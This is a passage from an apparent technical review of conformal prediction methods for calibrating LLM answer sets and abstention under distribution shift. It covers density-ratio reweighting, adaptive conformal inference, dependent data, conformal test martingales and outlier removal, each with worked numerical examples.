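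*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses density ratios to filter claims when the mix of prompts keeps changing. It updates its estimates of the ratios as new prompts arrive and reweights the calibration data each time. Hu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the actual hallucination rate and the target. This limit approaches zero as the numbers of rounds and calibration examples grow, so the guarantee is asymptotic. It also assumes covariate shift. Hu and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones on MedLFQA, WikiData and WildChat+. WildChat+, a new dataset of prompts written by users, is a more realistic test than a benchmark with an artificial shift.

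Zhou and Cheng (2025), in *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain*, consider models that continue training on one domain after another. They keep labelled questions from each domain. They estimate the mix of domains in a new, unlabelled batch by assigning each question to the domain with the most similar average embedding, then correcting for misassignments.

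For example, suppose the method assigns 90 percent of geography questions to geography, along with 20 percent of history questions. In a batch of 1,000, it assigns 620 to geography. If g is the true number of geography questions, then

0.9g + 0.2(1,000 − g) = 620,

so g = 600. The developer can then resample or reweight the calibration questions to match this mix of 60 and 40 percent. The correction fails if the embeddings can't distinguish the domains. If the method assigned half of each domain to geography, every mix would give the same count.

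The guarantee depends on this estimate and assumes that questions within each domain are exchangeable. The printed formula for the weights also needs a correction (this point is original analysis). It gives each calibration question its domain's estimated share of the new batch, without dividing by the number of calibration questions from that domain. If the estimated shares are 60 percent geography and 40 percent history, and the calibration set has 200 geography questions and 100 history questions, the total weights are 120 and 40, so geography gets 75 percent of the weight instead of 60. The formula works as printed only if every domain has the same number of calibration questions.

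Dennis Ulmer and colleagues published an earlier method in 2024 that works on individual tokens in translation and text generation. It finds the calibration tokens for which the model's internal state was most similar to its current state, weights them by similarity, and uses the weighted quantile to choose a set of possible next tokens. It assumes that similar states have similar score distributions, even though tokens in a text are not exchangeable. The DS-CP paper criticizes the method for using heuristic weights without a theoretical coverage guarantee. Because the weights depend on the data, the bound for fixed weights doesn't apply directly. Barber and colleagues describe a version for such weights, but it involves distances conditional on the weights, and those distances are also unknown.

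### Adjusting the threshold after each answer

If the system receives feedback after each question, it can correct the threshold without a model of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with the target α and update the level for the next question by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the answer set for question t missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which raises the threshold and makes the next set larger. With α = 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. The table shows five questions with 999 calibration scores, which stay the same for simplicity:

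| Question | αₜ | Rank of the threshold | Result | αₜ₊₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 900 | Covered | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | 900 | Missed | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | 904 | Missed | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | 909 | Covered | 0.0920 |
| 5 | 0.0920 | 908 | Covered | 0.0925 |

The long-run error rate approaches 10 percent for any sequence of questions. If αₜ falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so the next question can't be a miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next question is a miss and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which is possible only if there are about nine successes for every miss. After T questions, the error rate differs from α by at most

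(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ),

or 181/T in the example. This is 0.018 after 10,000 questions, but 0.18 after 1,000, which is too loose to be useful.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility. They show results for four of the 12 stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. Over two-year periods, the adaptive method's coverage stayed about as close to 90 percent as it would if errors were independent and occurred 10 percent of the time. A larger step size makes the method react faster but also makes the sets fluctuate more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that much of the original theory beyond the long-run result assumes a fixed reference distribution for the scores. Under a shift, a developer would want to update that distribution with recent data.

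The long-run guarantee does not limit the chance of error on the next answer. A system for multiple-choice questions could return all the options nine times in a row and none the tenth time, then repeat the pattern. Its long-run error rate would be exactly 10 percent, although every tenth set would be useless.

For open-ended questions, even the long-run guarantee can fail because of the feasibility limit on sampled answers (this is original analysis). If the model samples no acceptable answer for 20 percent of questions, αₜ keeps falling below zero, and the error rate never falls to 10 percent.

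A system that abstains can avoid this by counting only wrong answers as errors and lowering its threshold after each one. If it eventually withholds every answer, it makes no more errors, so its long-run joint error is bounded by the same reasoning. It needs feedback only on the answers it gives, but its selective error, the share of those answers that are wrong, could still be high.

Getting feedback is the main practical obstacle, since most users don't supply a reference answer. If people check a random one in 20 questions and the system updates only on those, 10,000 updates take about 200,000 questions. If the system relies on users' complaints instead, the guarantee applies to the rate of complaints rather than the rate of errors.

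### Questions that depend on earlier ones

Conversations and news events can make neighbouring questions similar even when there is no lasting shift. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, show that ordinary split conformal prediction can still work in such cases. They assume that the distribution stays the same over time and that questions far apart are nearly independent, a property called β-mixing. Coverage for a new question is then at least

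1 − α − ε_cal − δ_cal − ε_test.

The first two error terms concern the calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ_cal, the fraction of calibration scores below a given cut-off is within ε_cal of the true probability. The third, ε_test, limits how much the new question's dependence on earlier data can change its coverage. If the terms were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, the guaranteed coverage for a 90 percent target would be 86.5 percent.

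For example, suppose that before each question users have a 5 percent chance of switching to a topic drawn at random. The chance of no switch in 100 questions is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so a question that far from the calibration set is almost independent of it. In the earlier example, one hidden coin toss determined the difficulty of every question. Those questions are exchangeable, so the rank argument covers them, but this theorem does not because they never become independent and so are not β-mixing.

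Dependence also makes errors cluster. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, a summary of the later journal version, distinguishes the probability of covering one question from the fraction covered in a block of questions. Even if each question has a 90 percent chance of coverage, the fraction covered can be much lower in a block about one difficult topic. The theorem for blocks therefore also requires the test scores to be representative.

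Unlike Gibbs and Candès's long-run guarantee, these results bound the probability for a particular new question. But the error terms depend on how quickly the dependence fades, which the developer has to assume or estimate.

### Detecting a shift

A developer can test for a shift instead of correcting for it. A *conformal test martingale* does this by betting against exchangeability as questions arrive. The system compares each new score with all the earlier ones to calculate a conformal p-value, so that a high score gets a low p-value. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies its balance by 1.5 when the p-value is at most 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise.

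If the scores are exchangeable, the two outcomes are about equally likely and the bet has no expected profit. The chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is then at most 1 percent, however long the test runs. But if the scores rise so that 80 percent of p-values are at most 0.5, the money grows by about 20 percent per question and reaches 100 units after about 25 questions. Different bets can detect a fall in the scores or other changes. Barber and colleagues mention that Vovk and others had already found drift in the Australian electricity data that violated exchangeability.

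The test needs no labels, but it can't detect a change that affects only correctness, such as a new president whom the model doesn't know about. Detecting this requires checking some answers. Suppose a system's selective error should be at most 10 percent. A reviewer starts with 1 unit of money and checks randomly chosen answers, multiplying the money by 2 for each wrong answer and by 8/9 for each correct one. At an error rate of 10 percent, the expected factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate rises to 20 percent, the money takes about 100 checked answers to reach 100 units.

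An alarm doesn't always mean that a guarantee has failed, since some shifts leave it intact.

### Removing unusual questions

*SConU* (April 2025) uses conformal p-values to test each question separately. It excludes a new question as an outlier if the question's uncertainty is unusually high compared with that of the calibration questions. For a system that already abstains on high scores, this amounts to a second, higher threshold.

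Removing outliers changes what is guaranteed, even without a shift. Suppose answer sets have 90 percent coverage and the outlier test excludes 5 percent of questions (the calculations here are original analysis). If all the excluded questions would have been covered, coverage among the rest falls to 0.85/0.95, or 89.5 percent. If they would all have been missed, it rises to 0.90/0.95, or 94.7 percent. A useful uncertainty score would produce something closer to the second case, but exchangeability guarantees only the lower figure.

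Under a shift, questions that pass the test may still not be exchangeable with the calibration set. Suppose that n = 99, α = 0.1, and the test excludes questions with p-values of 0.05 or less. If every new score falls between the 90th and 95th smallest calibration scores, every p-value is between 0.06 and 0.10. The test excludes nothing, but every score is above τ, so participation is zero instead of 90 percent. A martingale that bets on low p-values would quickly detect this clustering, even though no single score is extreme. Confidently wrong answers are even harder to detect because their scores look normal both individually and together.

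### Whether feedback can replace knowledge of the shift

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman has argued that no method is robust to distribution shift without some knowledge of the shift. Barber and colleagues, discussing their own bound, similarly say that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new question comes from a distribution unlike anything in the calibration data.

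Online methods don't require the developer to know about the shift in advance. CoFact adapts to changes in the prompts as they arrive, but it assumes that the answers to a given prompt stay the same. Adaptive conformal inference can also adapt to changes in the answers, but only after it receives feedback on its errors.

The update rule determines how many errors this takes. Suppose that after a shift, αₜ has to fall from 0.10 to 0.02 to bring the error rate back to 10 percent. Adding up the updates shows that the number of misses above the usual 10 percent must be

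(0.10 − 0.02) / 0.005 = 16,

however quickly or slowly the shift happens. A step size of 0.02 would reduce this to four but make the threshold less stable. Feedback can therefore replace advance knowledge for a guarantee about long-run frequency, but the system learns about the shift by making those extra errors, and the next answer still has no guarantee.
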